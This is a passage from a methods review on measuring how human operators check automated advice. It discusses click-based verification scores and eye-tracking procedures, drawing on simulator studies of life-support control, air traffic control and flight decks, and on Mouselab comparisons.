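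Bahner and colleagues ran a companion experiment with a different kind of failure. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults to one group. The other group saw it announce all ten and was told only that failures were possible. Over the next 100 minutes, 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, did not announce the tenth or the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

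Participants who had experienced the silent failures clicked on readings about 19 times a minute while no alarm was on, compared with about 14 times in the other group. The first time the aid failed to flag a fault, 18% of them missed it, compared with 80% of the others. By the second silent fault, the difference had almost disappeared, presumably because everyone had now experienced one.

But experiencing silent failures did not make participants test the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant sources, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Earlier work in the same laboratory had found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training led people to test diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the system more closely between alarms. Operators seem to learn which function of the aid is unreliable instead of becoming more careful in general.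 A researcher who combined both kinds of checking in one score could miss or underestimate such an effect.

The companion experiment also provides some evidence that the proportion score predicts who will catch a wrong diagnosis. Participants who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant sources during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The aid was right on all nine of those faults, so the two groups differed before anyone had made the error. Only about six people caught the wrong diagnosis, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

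It is harder to explain why only 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, while 74% did in the companion experiment. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with so few participants. Part of the reason may be that one group in the first experiment had already met wrong diagnoses, whereas nobody in the companion experiment had. But if the first experiment's two groups were the same size, the unexposed group's rate would be only 42% even if it made all five errors, still well below 74%. Differences in the faults, the training or the participants must also have played a part, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice in general.

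### Fewer relevant readings, the same necessary ones

The first experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group never had an aid. The other three each used a different version of an aid that always supplied a diagnosis. The first version left the operator to work out what to do, the second also listed the appropriate actions, and the third carried out the whole procedure once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis.

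On a day after the training session, participants worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aid in the second, third and fourth. Each block contained six faults, matched across blocks in type and complexity so that changes in checking could not be due to easier or harder diagnoses. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, for an additional fault at the end of the fourth block.

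While the aid was reliable, AVIS-R fell significantly from the second block to the fourth, but AVIS-N stayed near 93.5%. AVIS-N was a little lower for the most complex faults. Verification time did not change significantly.

In the valve example, if an operator opens all three sources during the second block but only tank level and flow during the fourth, AVIS-R falls from 100% to 67% while AVIS-N stays at 100%. The skipped source, the pressure history, could not change the verdict as long as the other two readings were correct and the operator read them correctly.

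Manzey and colleagues interpret the pattern as optimization, because participants saved effort without making the diagnosis less certain. If so, AVIS-R penalizes experienced operators for checking more efficiently than beginners.

The argument is convincing only if the omitted readings were redundant. An unnecessary reading can still help an operator who overlooks a necessary one. Suppose the aid reports a blocked valve but the real fault is a failed sensor, and the operator overlooks each contradicting reading one time in five. An operator who checks only tank level and flow catches the error 80% of the time, because only flow contradicts the aid. The pressure history also contradicts it, so an operator who opens all three readings catches the error 96% of the time, assuming the oversights are independent. If the real fault is a leak, opening the pressure history does not help, because it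 looks the same as for a blocked valve.

Leaving out a relevant source can therefore be efficient for some faults but reduce protection against others. To find out which, a researcher could test whether people who kept opening the extra readings caught the wrong diagnosis more often than people who had stopped. A difference would not prove that the extra readings helped, since careful people may both open more readings and read them more closely. But finding no difference in a large enough sample would strengthen the case for optimization.

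The group without an aid could help show whether the aid caused the decline, because its participants met the same faults and had just as much practice. If they too had opened fewer of the relevant sources over time while still finding the right diagnosis, the decline would probably reflect growing familiarity with the system. If only the aided groups had done so, reliance on the aid would be the more likely explanation. Manzey and colleagues analysed changes in sampling only for the three aided groups, so the experiment leaves this question open.

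Participants whose aid carried out the repair itself spent significantly less time before accepting a diagnosis than those whose aid supplied only a diagnosis. The average time to the correct repair order was 20.9 seconds for the first group and 28.3 seconds for the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants with the more capable aid put less effort into checking, and the click data support this for the most complex faults. Across all faults, however, the groups did not differ significantly in either AVIS-R or AVIS-N. Some of the 7.4-second difference may be the time it takes to find a repair in a menu, which participants with the more capable aid did not have to do.

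## Recording gaze: from eye position to a list of inspected sources

Researchers can use clicks to record checks only when a task hides its readings until the operator clicks on them. In most cockpits and control rooms the readings stay in view, and operators check one by looking at it. An eye tracker can record those looks, but its output is a series of gaze positions, from 50 to 2,000 a second in the studies described here. The researcher has to convert that series into a list of the sources each operator inspected, and every step of the conversion can add false checks or miss real ones.

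### How a camera estimates gaze

Most current eye trackers film the eye under infrared light, which *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* describes as the dominant technique. In each image, the software finds the centre of the pupil and the lamp's small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. The pupil moves further across the image than the reflection when the eye rotates, but both move by about the same amount when the head shifts slightly. The offset between them therefore depends mainly on the eye's rotation.

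Eyes differ in shape, so the software must be calibrated for each person. The participant looks at a series of targets in known positions, and the software fits a formula that converts offsets into screen coordinates. The researcher then validates the calibration by having the participant look at targets again and measuring how far the recorded positions fall from the true ones.

*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) sorts trackers by how freely the head can move. Some need a chin rest, which is tolerable for a short laboratory task with small gauges. Others sit below the monitor and work as long as the head stays within a certain space, which is more practical for someone who uses a mouse and keyboard for several hours. Eye-tracking glasses let the wearer turn and walk around.

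Eye-tracking glasses record where the eyes point relative to the head, so the researcher also needs a video of the scene to work out what the wearer was looking at. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) report in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* that coding such video by hand can take nine minutes for each minute of recording. Software can do much of this coding if there are printed markers around the display. *How robust are wearable eye trackers* (2022) explains that glasses also lose accuracy if they slip, or if the wearer looks at something much nearer or further away than the calibration targets.

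### Accuracy, precision and lost data

How far a researcher can trust a gaze recording depends partly on its accuracy and precision. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, define accuracy as the closeness of the recorded gaze position to the true one. Researchers express the error as an angle at the eye, which is about 0.5 degrees at best for ordinary video trackers. Precision is the closeness of repeated measurements while the eye stays still. A tracker can be precise but inaccurate if it records every sample in a tight cluster one gauge to the left of where the person is looking.

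A common measure of imprecision is the square root of the average of θ², where θ is the distance between each sample and the next during a steady look. Another is the standard deviation of the samples around their centre.

Eye-tracking accuracy changes during a session as the participant slumps in the chair or their pupils change size. Many video trackers register a change in pupil size as a small shift in gaze. Pupils also widen with mental effort, so an aid that makes the task easier could slightly shift the recorded gaze even if operators look at the same places with and without it.

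Lost data are samples in which the tracker could not find the eye. In *Validation of Gazepoint low-cost eye-tracking and psychophysiology bundle* (2021), a test of an inexpensive tracker, calibration error averaged 0.98 degrees and 8.3% of gaze data were missing. Losses grew over the session and fell after recalibration. Studies of automated advice are particularly vulnerable because the wrong advice often comes near the end, as it did in the life-support experiments. Recalibrating just before the wrong advice would help but might alert participants, so it is better to recalibrate before every block.

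Niehorster and colleagues note that people tend to look at the part of an interface they are clicking. A researcher can use this to track drift without interrupting participants. If participants order a repair by clicking a button, the distance between the button and the recorded gaze at that moment gives a rough accuracy check on every trial.

The percentage of lost data depends on how the researcher calculates it. Suppose a tracker that should record 250 samples a second runs for 20 seconds. It should deliver 5,000 samples, but it delivers 4,600 and marks 100 of those as invalid. Dividing the invalid samples by those delivered gives a loss of 2.2%. But only 4,500 samples are usable, so the real loss is 10% of the expected 5,000. Niehorster and colleagues recommend the calculation based on expected samples for trackers that skip samples when they can't detect the eye.

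Blinks alone can account for the loss of up to about 10% of gaze data. In a 20-second decision, that is two seconds, long enough for several glances at a gauge. If the operator never appears to look at a necessary source, but the record has a gap long enough to include a look, the researcher should score that source as unknown instead of unchecked.

### Finding fixations

A fixation is a period when gaze stays nearly still on one place, and a saccade is the fast eye movement between fixations. People take in little visual detail during a saccade, so gaze samples that cross a gauge on the way to somewhere else should not count as a check of that gauge.

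Software commonly separates fixations from saccades by speed. It calculates how fast gaze moved between samples, labels anything above a threshold (often about 30 degrees a second) as a saccade, and groups the rest into fixations. Another method identifies fixations as runs of samples that stay close together for some minimum time, such as 100 milliseconds.

Noise can make the speed method mistake a steady look for movement. At 250 samples a second, noise that shifts the recorded position by 0.1 degrees between samples registers as movement at 25 degrees a second, just below the threshold. Noise of 0.3 degrees registers as 75 degrees a second, so the software splits one steady look into short fixations. If the researcher then discards short fixations, the look may disappear from the data. A participant with a noisy recording would then appear to check less than one with a clean recording.

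Smoothing gaze data reduces noise but can create looks that never happened. Two NASA flight-simulator studies, *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* (Dill and Young) and the later *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State* (Dill, Young and colleagues), recorded gaze 50 times a second and averaged each sample with the two before it. If a pilot's eyes jump from a display on the left to one on the right, the first two averages after the jump fall one third and two thirds of the way across. The smoothed record can therefore place the pilot's gaze on an instrument in the middle that the pilot skipped, for up to 40 milliseconds. Researchers who smooth data this way need to ignore looks that short.

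### Drawing areas around the sources

An area of interest is a region of the display to which the researcher assigns gaze samples or fixations. To list the gauges an operator inspected, the researcher draws one area around each gauge and checks which fixations fall inside it.

The required size of the areas depends on the eye tracker's accuracy. For a participant sitting 65 cm from the screen, an error of 0.5 degrees is 65 × tan(0.5°) = 0.57 cm. Suppose the gauges are 1.5 cm wide and stand side by side without a gap, and a participant looks 0.5 cm to the right of one gauge's centre. If the error is to the right, the recorded position is 1.07 cm from the centre, but the gauge ends at 0.75 cm. The record therefore omits the real check and includes a false check of the neighbouring gauge.

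Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin around each source at least as large as the tracker's error. Here that adds about 0.6 cm on every side, making each area about 2.7 cm wide. The gauges must then be at least 1.2 cm apart, or their areas will overlap. With an error of 1 degree, the margin grows to 1.1 cm and the gap to 2.3 cm. Niehorster and colleagues describe an earlier study of eye contact during a collaborative task in which the error of eye-tracking glasses ranged from 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, that is 2 to 3.8 cm, which is accurate enough to tell one monitor from another but not one small gauge from the next.

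Experts disagree on how large an area should be. Hooge and colleagues cite one recommendation of at least 1 to 1.5 degrees, and another of 3.2 degrees (3.6 cm at a viewing distance of 65 cm) to capture 80% of fixations even with a very good tracker. They consider the larger figure too pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that people look equally often at every part of an object, whereas fixations usually cluster near the centre. They suggest repeating the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas to see whether the conclusion changes.

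A researcher who designs the display can move the gauges apart, but this may alter the behaviour under study. Eisma and colleagues found that glance rates depended less on the speed of a dial when the layout required long eye movements. The spacing should therefore be the same in every condition.

Wide spacing also makes it harder to read one gauge while looking at another. People can sometimes read an object without looking straight at it, especially when little else is nearby. If an operator can read the tank level while looking at the flow meter, the absence of a fixation on the tank does not show that the operator missed the reading. Hooge and colleagues describe a quick test in which an experimenter slowly moves the tip of a capped pen away from the object while an observer follows the tip with their eyes and says "stop" when they can no longer identify the object. For a gauge, the observer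 should say "stop" when they can no longer read its value. If they can still read it when the pen reaches the next gauge, the researcher can use smaller numerals or move the gauges further apart.

Fixations outside every area should keep the label "none", because assigning them to the nearest area can count a pause on an empty part of the screen as a check. An area should also not contain both advice and raw data. Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, recorded the gaze of 18 professional forecasters who used four maps to judge the risk of flash floods. In some trials, an automated aid outlined high-risk regions on one of the maps. The researchers treated each map as one area, so a fixation on the map with the outlines could be a look at the aid's output or at the streamflow data beneath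 it. The aid calculated its outlines from data shown on another of the four maps, so looks from the outlines to that map would be better evidence of checking.

### What each measure can answer

Once every fixation has a label, the researcher can calculate several measures for the period between the advice and the decision. Here, a visit is an unbroken series of fixations on the same area.

| Measure | What it is | Verification question |
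|---|---|---|
| Fixation on a source | At least one fixation in its area | Did the operator look at this source at all? |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the advice to the first fixation in the area | How soon did the operator look, and was it before the decision? |
| Dwell time | Time spent in the area, per visit or in total | Was the look long enough to read the value? |
| Revisit | A return to an area after looking elsewhere | Did the operator look again, perhaps to confirm a value or see whether it had changed? |
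| Transition | A move from one area directly to another | Did the operator go from the advice to the raw data, or compare two readings? |

Saccades matter here mainly because they mark where one fixation ends and the next begins. Gaze measures are easy to over-interpret. A long dwell may mean that the operator is reading carefully or that the gauge is hard to read. Many transitions between two gauges may mean that the operator is comparing them or has forgotten the first value.

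Total dwell time is a particularly weak measure of verification, because it depends on what else the operator has to do. In the earlier NASA study, the pilot at the controls spent 54% of the time looking out of the window or at the transparent display in front of it. In the later study, which had different crews and more system failures, the figure was 28%. Neither percentage measures whether a pilot checked a particular reading when it mattered.

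### A worked example

In the valve example from the earlier sections, the aid reports a blocked valve. The operator can confirm this by checking the tank level and either the flow or the pressure history. Suppose all the readings are now permanently visible, and an arrow beside the tank level shows whether it is falling, so one look is enough. The areas include a margin of 0.6 cm. In the following invented record, the advice appears at 0 seconds and the operator orders the repair at 5.20 seconds.

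| Time (s) | Duration (ms) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40–1.30 | 900 | Aid's diagnosis |
| 1.34–1.42 | 80 | Tank level |
| 1.46–1.86 | 400 | Carbon dioxide |
| 1.90–2.40 | 500 | Flow |
| 2.44–2.66 | 220 | Flow |
| 2.70–2.85 | 150 | Tank level |
| 2.85–3.15 | 300 | No data |
| 3.20–3.70 | 500 | None (0.8 cm from the tank gauge) |
| 3.75–5.20 | 1,450 | Repair menu (several fixations) |

The operator first fixated the tank level after 1.34 seconds and the flow after 1.90 seconds. The two fixations on flow form one visit with a dwell time of 720 milliseconds. The operator visited the tank level twice, with a total dwell time of 230 milliseconds, and never fixated the pressure history.

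If any fixation counts as an inspection, the operator checked both the tank level and the flow, so the check was complete. It is still complete if a visit must last at least 100 milliseconds, because the second visit to the tank level lasted 150. If each visit must last at least 200 milliseconds, neither visit to the tank level counts. The operator appears to have checked only the flow, which is not enough to distinguish a blocked valve from a leak. If the 200-millisecond minimum applies to total dwell time instead, the tank level counts as inspected, because the two visits together reach the minimum.

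The 300-millisecond gap in the data also makes the length of the second visit uncertain. If the tracker lost an open eye that was still on the tank gauge, the visit may have lasted 450 milliseconds, which would pass any of these minimums. But the gap could be a blink, during which the operator saw nothing. Some trackers record how far the eyelids are open, which would show whether the operator blinked.

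With a margin of 0.6 cm, the half-second fixation 0.8 cm from the tank gauge does not count as a look at any source. But if a validation at the end of the block shows that the error has grown to 0.9 degrees, or about 1 cm, the operator may well have been looking at the tank. Whether the operator's check for this one decision counts as complete therefore depends on three choices by the researcher.

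The minimum dwell should therefore be based on evidence about the task. Before the experiment, the researcher can show trained participants each gauge for 50, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, cover it immediately with a pattern, and ask what it showed. The shortest duration at which they nearly always answer correctly is a defensible minimum. This minimum may differ between gauges, since a red or green lamp takes less time to read than a column of figures. Without the arrow in the example, the operator would have to look at the tank twice, some time apart, and compare what they saw, so the standard would have to include a revisit.

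A look that meets the minimum duration shows only that the operator could have read the gauge, not that they took in the value. The researcher should repeat the analysis with several minimums. If half the incomplete checks become complete when the minimum falls from 200 to 150 milliseconds, a claim about how many operators failed to look is not very reliable.

### Reporting data quality

Readers can judge such choices only if researchers report them. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, list 12 items that every study should report. The items include the tracker's model and software version, the sampling rate, head restraint, lighting, calibration, measurement uncertainty, processing steps and data loss. Studies that report positions on a screen should also give the viewing distance, because readers need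 it to convert degrees into centimetres.

Dunn and colleagues also ask researchers to report signal delays when they combine recordings from different devices. This applies to any study that compares gaze with a separate log of advice and decisions. If the eye tracker's clock and the log's clock differ by 200 milliseconds, a look just after the decision can appear to come before it.

The guideline is partly based on a longer review by Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2023), *Eye tracking*, which the journal has retracted, so researchers should not cite the review to support their choices. The checklist came from a consensus process, and Niehorster and colleagues still build on it in their 2026 guidance. They go further by asking researchers to report accuracy even for trackers that need no calibration. They also insist that the figures come from every recording in the analysis, because a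 manufacturer's specification or a pilot study reveals little about the data behind the conclusions. Their free program, ETDQualitizer, calculates accuracy, precision and data loss in a web browser and writes the sentences for the report.

An average over the whole session can still hide data loss at the moments when operators are likely to check the advice. For example, a tracker might lose 3% of samples overall but 15% in the seconds after the advice appears, because operators lean towards the screen to read it. Many checks may then be missing from the recording. Researchers should therefore report accuracy near the necessary sources and data loss between advice and decision, separately for each condition. Hooge and colleagues add that researchers should publish the areas of interest, as coordinates or images, because two laboratories that draw different areas can reach different conclusions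 from the same gaze data.

### Controllers and pilots

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested whether experienced air traffic controllers look at the raw data less when an aid warns them of aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers worked in a simulation in which pilots chose their own routes. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved performance and reduced mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Those who missed the conflict had fixated the radar display less with the aid than without it.

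Reduced looking at the radar display supports the explanation that controllers missed the conflict because they failed to look, but the display shows many aircraft. A controller may look at it less and still see the two aircraft in conflict, or look at it often and never see those two. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to define an area around each aircraft that moves with it, and the aircraft must be far enough apart for the tracker to tell which one the controller is looking at. If this explanation is right, controllers who caught the conflict with the aid should have reduced their looking less than those who missed it.

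Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) studied 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Each flew an hour-long scenario in a full-mission simulator, with events chosen to make the automation difficult to follow. The pilots monitored basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, or to notice when the automation changed mode. In other cases they looked at the mode indication but did not process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

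In the earlier NASA study, ten airline crews flew more than 230 simulated approaches. The pilot at the controls looked at the mode display every 9.5 seconds on average, and the pilot monitoring the flight every 4.1 seconds. Most looks lasted less than three seconds. Dill and Young then examined the five seconds before and after each change of autopilot mode, and found that pilots looked at the mode display slightly less than usual. They concluded that pilots were probably not seeing the changes happen. But half of that period comes before the change, when there was nothing new to see. A drop before the change could cancel out a rise after it, so the time from the change to the first fixation on the display would be a better test.

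The later study used that measure with 11 crews, who flew a simulator scenario based on a 2009 Turkish Airlines accident in which a faulty radio altimeter caused the automation to reduce thrust during the approach. The only signs of the failure in the simulator were a small altitude figure and a change on the mode display. Eight of the 11 pilots at the controls looked at the mode display within five seconds. But in five flights, the monitoring pilot took more than 18 seconds to look at it.

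If monitoring pilots looked at random moments at their usual rate, once every 4.1 seconds on average, the chance of going 18 seconds without a look would be e^(−18/4.1), or about 1%, but this happened on five of the 11 flights. For the pilots at the controls, the same calculation gives a 41% chance of a look within five seconds, but 73% looked that soon. The calculation is rough, since the two studies used different crews and pilots don't look at random. Still, it suggests that the failure drew the attention of the pilot at the controls, perhaps because the aircraft began to behave oddly, while something else occupied the monitoring pilot.

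An early look did not always help. In one flight, the pilot at the controls glanced at the mode display, but the cockpit recording contains no mention of the mode change, and the monitoring pilot took 35 seconds to look. In another, the monitoring pilot looked at the display after two seconds and kept looking for 11 seconds, and the aircraft remained more stable. Several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation.

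### Dividing attention among aids of different reliability

An operator who supervises several automated systems has to decide which to check most. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays in a simulation of unmanned aircraft. The automation was right 70% of the time on one display, 85% on another and 95% on the third. Each participant did the task under both high and low workload.

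Participants divided their gaze about equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. Their ability to detect failures also changed little with reliability, though it was worse under high workload. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people trust the system as a whole, forming one opinion of the automation instead of a separate one for each display.

Whether looking equally at all three displays was a mistake depends on the normative model. Under the cost rule described earlier, the benefit of a check is proportional to how often the aid is wrong. If mistakes are equally serious on all three displays, a check of the 70% display is worth six times as much as a check of the 95% display, because its automation is wrong 30% of the time instead of 5%. Equal attention would then be wasteful, at least for participants who had worked out how reliable each display was.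 But under a standard that does not depend on reliability, such as Bagheri and Jamieson's, equal attention could have been exactly right.

Participants also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm prompts the operator to check at a particular moment, but the operator notices a miss only by looking at the right raw data unprompted. Total gaze on each display cannot distinguish prompted from unprompted checks, so looks after an alarm and looks between alarms need separate scores, as clicks did in the life-support experiments.

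## Choosing between gaze and clicks, or combining them

Click logs and gaze records can both show checks that never took place, and both miss some real ones. In the life-support simulation, an operator might click on the tank level, remember that a carbon dioxide entry is due, and order the repair without looking back at the tank. The click log would still show a check. On an open display, where every reading stays in view, an operator might rest their eyes on the tank gauge while trying to remember where the repair menu is, and the gaze record would show this as a check.

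| | Clicks on covered readings | Gaze on an open display |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a check | Opening a reading | A long enough look at a reading |
| False positives | Readings opened but not read | Idle looks, tracker error |
| False negatives | Readings remembered from before or worked out from others | Readings seen from the corner of the eye, lost data |
| Added effort | A mouse action for each reading | Little after calibration |
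| Realism | Good if the real system also hides readings | Good if readings normally stay in view |
| Sample size and expense | Hundreds of people online, cheaply | Usually one person at a time, with special equipment |

Clicking to see information is natural for a recruiter who has to open each application anyway, but not for a pilot whose instruments are always in view. A click log also doesn't record whether the operator read the advice, unless the researcher hides the advice behind a click too.

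### What covering the readings changes

Opening a covered reading takes more effort than glancing at a visible one, so a click log may record less checking than the same people would do on an open display. Researchers who study how people gather information before a choice have compared eye tracking and logged openings directly. Their standard tool is Mouselab, a program that shows the options and their features as a table of covered boxes. Each box opens only while the cursor is over it, and the computer logs the order and length of the openings.

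In 1996 Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson compared Mouselab with eye tracking on an open display, using choices among apartments and gambles. *Decision moving window* (Franco-Watkins and Johnson, 2011) reports that the two methods produced strongly correlated measures. People looked at a smaller share of the information on the open display than in Mouselab, although Lohse and Johnson had expected them to search more with eye tracking on every measure.

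Franco-Watkins and Johnson point out that this comparison changed two things, because Mouselab both covers the information and makes people use a mouse. To separate the two, they added a gaze-contingent display, which covers every item except the one the person is looking at. Their 71 participants judged which of three films had earned the most, using a table of 12 plus and minus signs. Franco-Watkins and Johnson then repeated the comparison in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice* (2011) with 78 students, 26 per method, who chose between gambles described by eight numbers.

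| Average per decision | Open display | Gaze-contingent display | Mouselab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: number of looks | 42 | 49 | 20 |
| Films: items inspected at least once | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| Films: share of looks that were repeats | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Films: time per look | 188 ms | 289 ms | 643 ms |
| Gambles: number of looks | 18 | 13 | 16 |
| Gambles: items inspected at least once | 91% | 99% | nearly 100% |
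| Gambles: share of looks that were repeats | 49% | 31% | 38% |
| Gambles: time per look | 271 ms | 475 ms | 574 ms |

In both studies, people using Mouselab inspected more of the items at least once than people on the open display, but returned to them less often. The results differ on why they returned less. In the film study, covering the items made almost no difference to repeat looks, but having to uncover them with the mouse more than halved repeat looks. In the gamble study, covering the items reduced repeat looks, and using the mouse made no significant further difference. Franco-Watkins and Johnson suggest that people double-check more when a question has a correct answer and looking takes little effort. But in the film study, the gaze-contingent group came from a different university from the other two groups, so differences between the students may also have contributed.

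The direction of the bias therefore depends on the measure. Covering the readings will probably raise a proportion such as AVIS-R, which counts each source once, but it will lower a count of revisits.

Covering the readings can also make people open fewer of them over time. Over the six blocks of the film task, the Mouselab group's average fell from 25 to 15 openings per decision, and the share of items they opened at all fell from 98% to 86%. Neither eye-tracking group showed a systematic decline. The task had no decision aid, so growing reliance on advice cannot explain the drop. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants also opened a smaller share of the relevant readings over time, perhaps partly because they tired of clicking.

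The comparison with an unaided group described earlier would also show this effect, as long as that group's readings are covered too. If the share of readings opened falls from 90% to 70% with the aid and from 90% to 80% without it, the aid accounts for about half of the drop with the aid.

Making information harder to reach may also change how people combine it. In *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013) had 83 students judge which of two cities was larger from four clues, shown either in a tidy table or scattered over a map. They used each student's choices, decision times and confidence to infer whether the student had combined all the clues at once or worked through them step by step. Combining them all at once best described 57% of the students when they used the table, but only 22% when they used the map. They cite earlier research that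 found a similar shift between open and covered tables.

An operator who sees four gauges together might notice that one doesn't fit the others, while one who opens them one by one has to remember each value and may stop once a reading seems decisive. A click study could therefore misjudge how often operators catch wrong advice, even if it correctly records which readings they opened.

### Whether comparisons between groups survive

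Researchers who use clicks can reply that the added effort is the same for everyone, so comparisons between groups are still valid. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012) provide some support for this in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes*. Earlier Mouselab studies had found that people spend a larger share of their time on probabilities when they choose between two gambles than when they price one. Kim and colleagues tested 24 people with an eye tracker and an open display, and they also looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing.

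But the same added effort can affect two groups differently. Suppose a wrong decision wastes 300 seconds and a check catches 70% of errors. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, checking saves an average of 4.2 seconds in a group whose aid is right 98% of the time and 2.1 seconds in a group whose aid is right 99% of the time. If a glance takes one second, checking is worthwhile in both groups. If opening a covered reading takes three seconds, checking is worthwhile only in the group with the less reliable aid. A click study could then find a difference between the groups that would not exist on an open display.

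The researcher can reduce this risk by putting the readings in large, closely spaced boxes that open without delay. They can also test a small additional group on an open display to see whether the main contrast still appears when looking takes almost no effort.

### Idle looks and the corner of the eye

On an open display, an operator's eyes may land on a gauge by accident. Suppose a gauge covers 5% of the screen and an operator who is deep in thought makes ten fixations at random places. The chance that at least one lands on the gauge is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A minimum dwell time removes some of these false checks, but not all, because people can also hold their gaze still while thinking.

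To estimate how often operators look at a gauge by accident, researchers can add one that is unrelated to the advice but the same size and equally easy to notice. If operators look at this gauge in 30% of decisions and at the gauge needed to check the advice in 50%, many of the looks at the needed gauge may also be accidental.

Peripheral vision causes the opposite error, because an operator can take in a reading without fixating on it. This may be why people using the open display inspected only 77% of the items in the film task, since a plus or minus sign is easy to recognize from the corner of the eye. Franco-Watkins and Johnson also suggest that covered boxes make people feel obliged to uncover everything. The eye tracker missed real checks if the first explanation is right, while Mouselab prompted extra ones if the second is. A researcher could test this by making the signs on the open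 display too small to read without looking straight at them. If people then inspected nearly all of the items, the first explanation would be more likely.

A third possible explanation is that people who had read one probability in a gamble may have worked out the other, since the two add up to 100%. An operator may likewise be able to infer one reading from another, so the list of necessary sources should allow for this, whichever method the researcher uses.

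### Gaze-contingent displays as a compromise

A gaze-contingent display stops operators from reading a gauge out of the corner of the eye but lets them open it with a glance. The advice can also stay visible while the tracker records when the operator reads it. In the film study, Franco-Watkins and Johnson left the row and column labels uncovered and could still count looks at them. With Mouselab, they would have had to cover the labels to count those looks.

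The eye tracker has to stay accurate throughout the session, because an error can uncover the wrong reading. Franco-Watkins and Johnson used a tracker that recorded gaze 50 times a second, with an accuracy of 0.5 degrees. A short delay before a reading appears can keep it covered when the eyes only sweep across it, but a longer delay slows checking. An idle look that lasts long enough will still uncover the reading.

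Covering the readings may affect decisions as well as looking. In the gamble study, the method made no significant difference to choices overall. But when one gamble offered an almost certain medium prize, the gaze-contingent group chose the riskier gamble 59% of the time, compared with 39% for the Mouselab group. Franco-Watkins and Johnson had not predicted this difference, so it may be due to chance. Still, a researcher should not assume that operators would accept wrong advice as often on an open display as on a covered one.

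Gaze-contingent displays and readings that open with a click are unsuitable for studying salience, because a red warning cannot attract attention while it is covered.

### Webcam tracking for large samples

A webcam tracker estimates gaze from ordinary video of the participant's face, so hundreds of people can take part at home. In *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve*, Battocletti, Desiato and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 US residents to look at smartwatch advertisements. One advertisement mentioned a climate target, which was explained with bullet points, with colour coding or not at all.

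Battocletti and colleagues included recordings with errors of up to 10 degrees in their main analysis, then repeated it with a limit of 3 degrees. In the main analysis, the tracker recorded no fixation on the relevant part of the screen for 50% of the people who saw no explanation, 38% of those who saw bullet points and 20% of those who saw colours. Such data can show that one display attracts more looks than another, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular person did not look.

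At a viewing distance of 60 cm, a gaze error of 3 degrees is about 3.1 cm on the screen. A source 4 cm wide with that margin on each side takes up 10.3 cm, so a laptop screen 34 cm wide has room for three sources side by side. With an error of 10 degrees, each source would take up about 25 cm, leaving room for only one. A webcam might therefore distinguish looks at the advice on the left of the screen from looks at a document on the right, but not looks at one gauge from looks at the gauge next to it.

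A large sample can compensate for some of this inaccuracy. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another check a source, and the tracker misses 30% of real checks and records a false one for 10% of people who did not check. The recorded rates are then 58% and 46%, so the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 270 people per group instead of 80. But extra participants don't help if the tracker misses more checks in one group than in the other, perhaps because that group's display makes people lean closer to the screen.

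Clicks are usually a better choice for online studies if the sources can be hidden until clicked without making the task too artificial. MouselabWEB, an open-source version of Mouselab, runs in a browser without extra software. Researchers still use it. For example, *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* uses it to compare how long people look at carbon emissions and at bonus payments.

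### Clicks for access, gaze for reading time

In a combined study, the researcher keeps each reading covered until the operator clicks on it, and uses an eye tracker to measure how long the operator looks at it while it is open. In the following invented record, the aid reports a blocked valve, each reading stays open for ten seconds, and the operator orders the repair 15 seconds after the advice appears. The researcher has set 200 milliseconds as the minimum time needed to read a value.

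| Source | Open before the decision | Gaze on it while open |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 3–13 s | 720 ms |
| Tank level | 8–15 s | 0 ms |
| Pressure history | Never | 0 ms |

The click log shows a complete check, because the operator opened the flow and tank level readings, which together are enough to test the diagnosis. But the gaze record shows that the operator could not have read the tank level, and the flow alone cannot distinguish a blocked valve from a leak. Without the eye tracker, a researcher might conclude that this operator had seen the tank level and discounted it.

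The clicks also help to interpret the gaze data. A fixation on a covered gauge cannot be a check, however long it lasts. People tend to look at a gauge just before they click to uncover it, so the researcher should count fixations only from the moment the reading appears.

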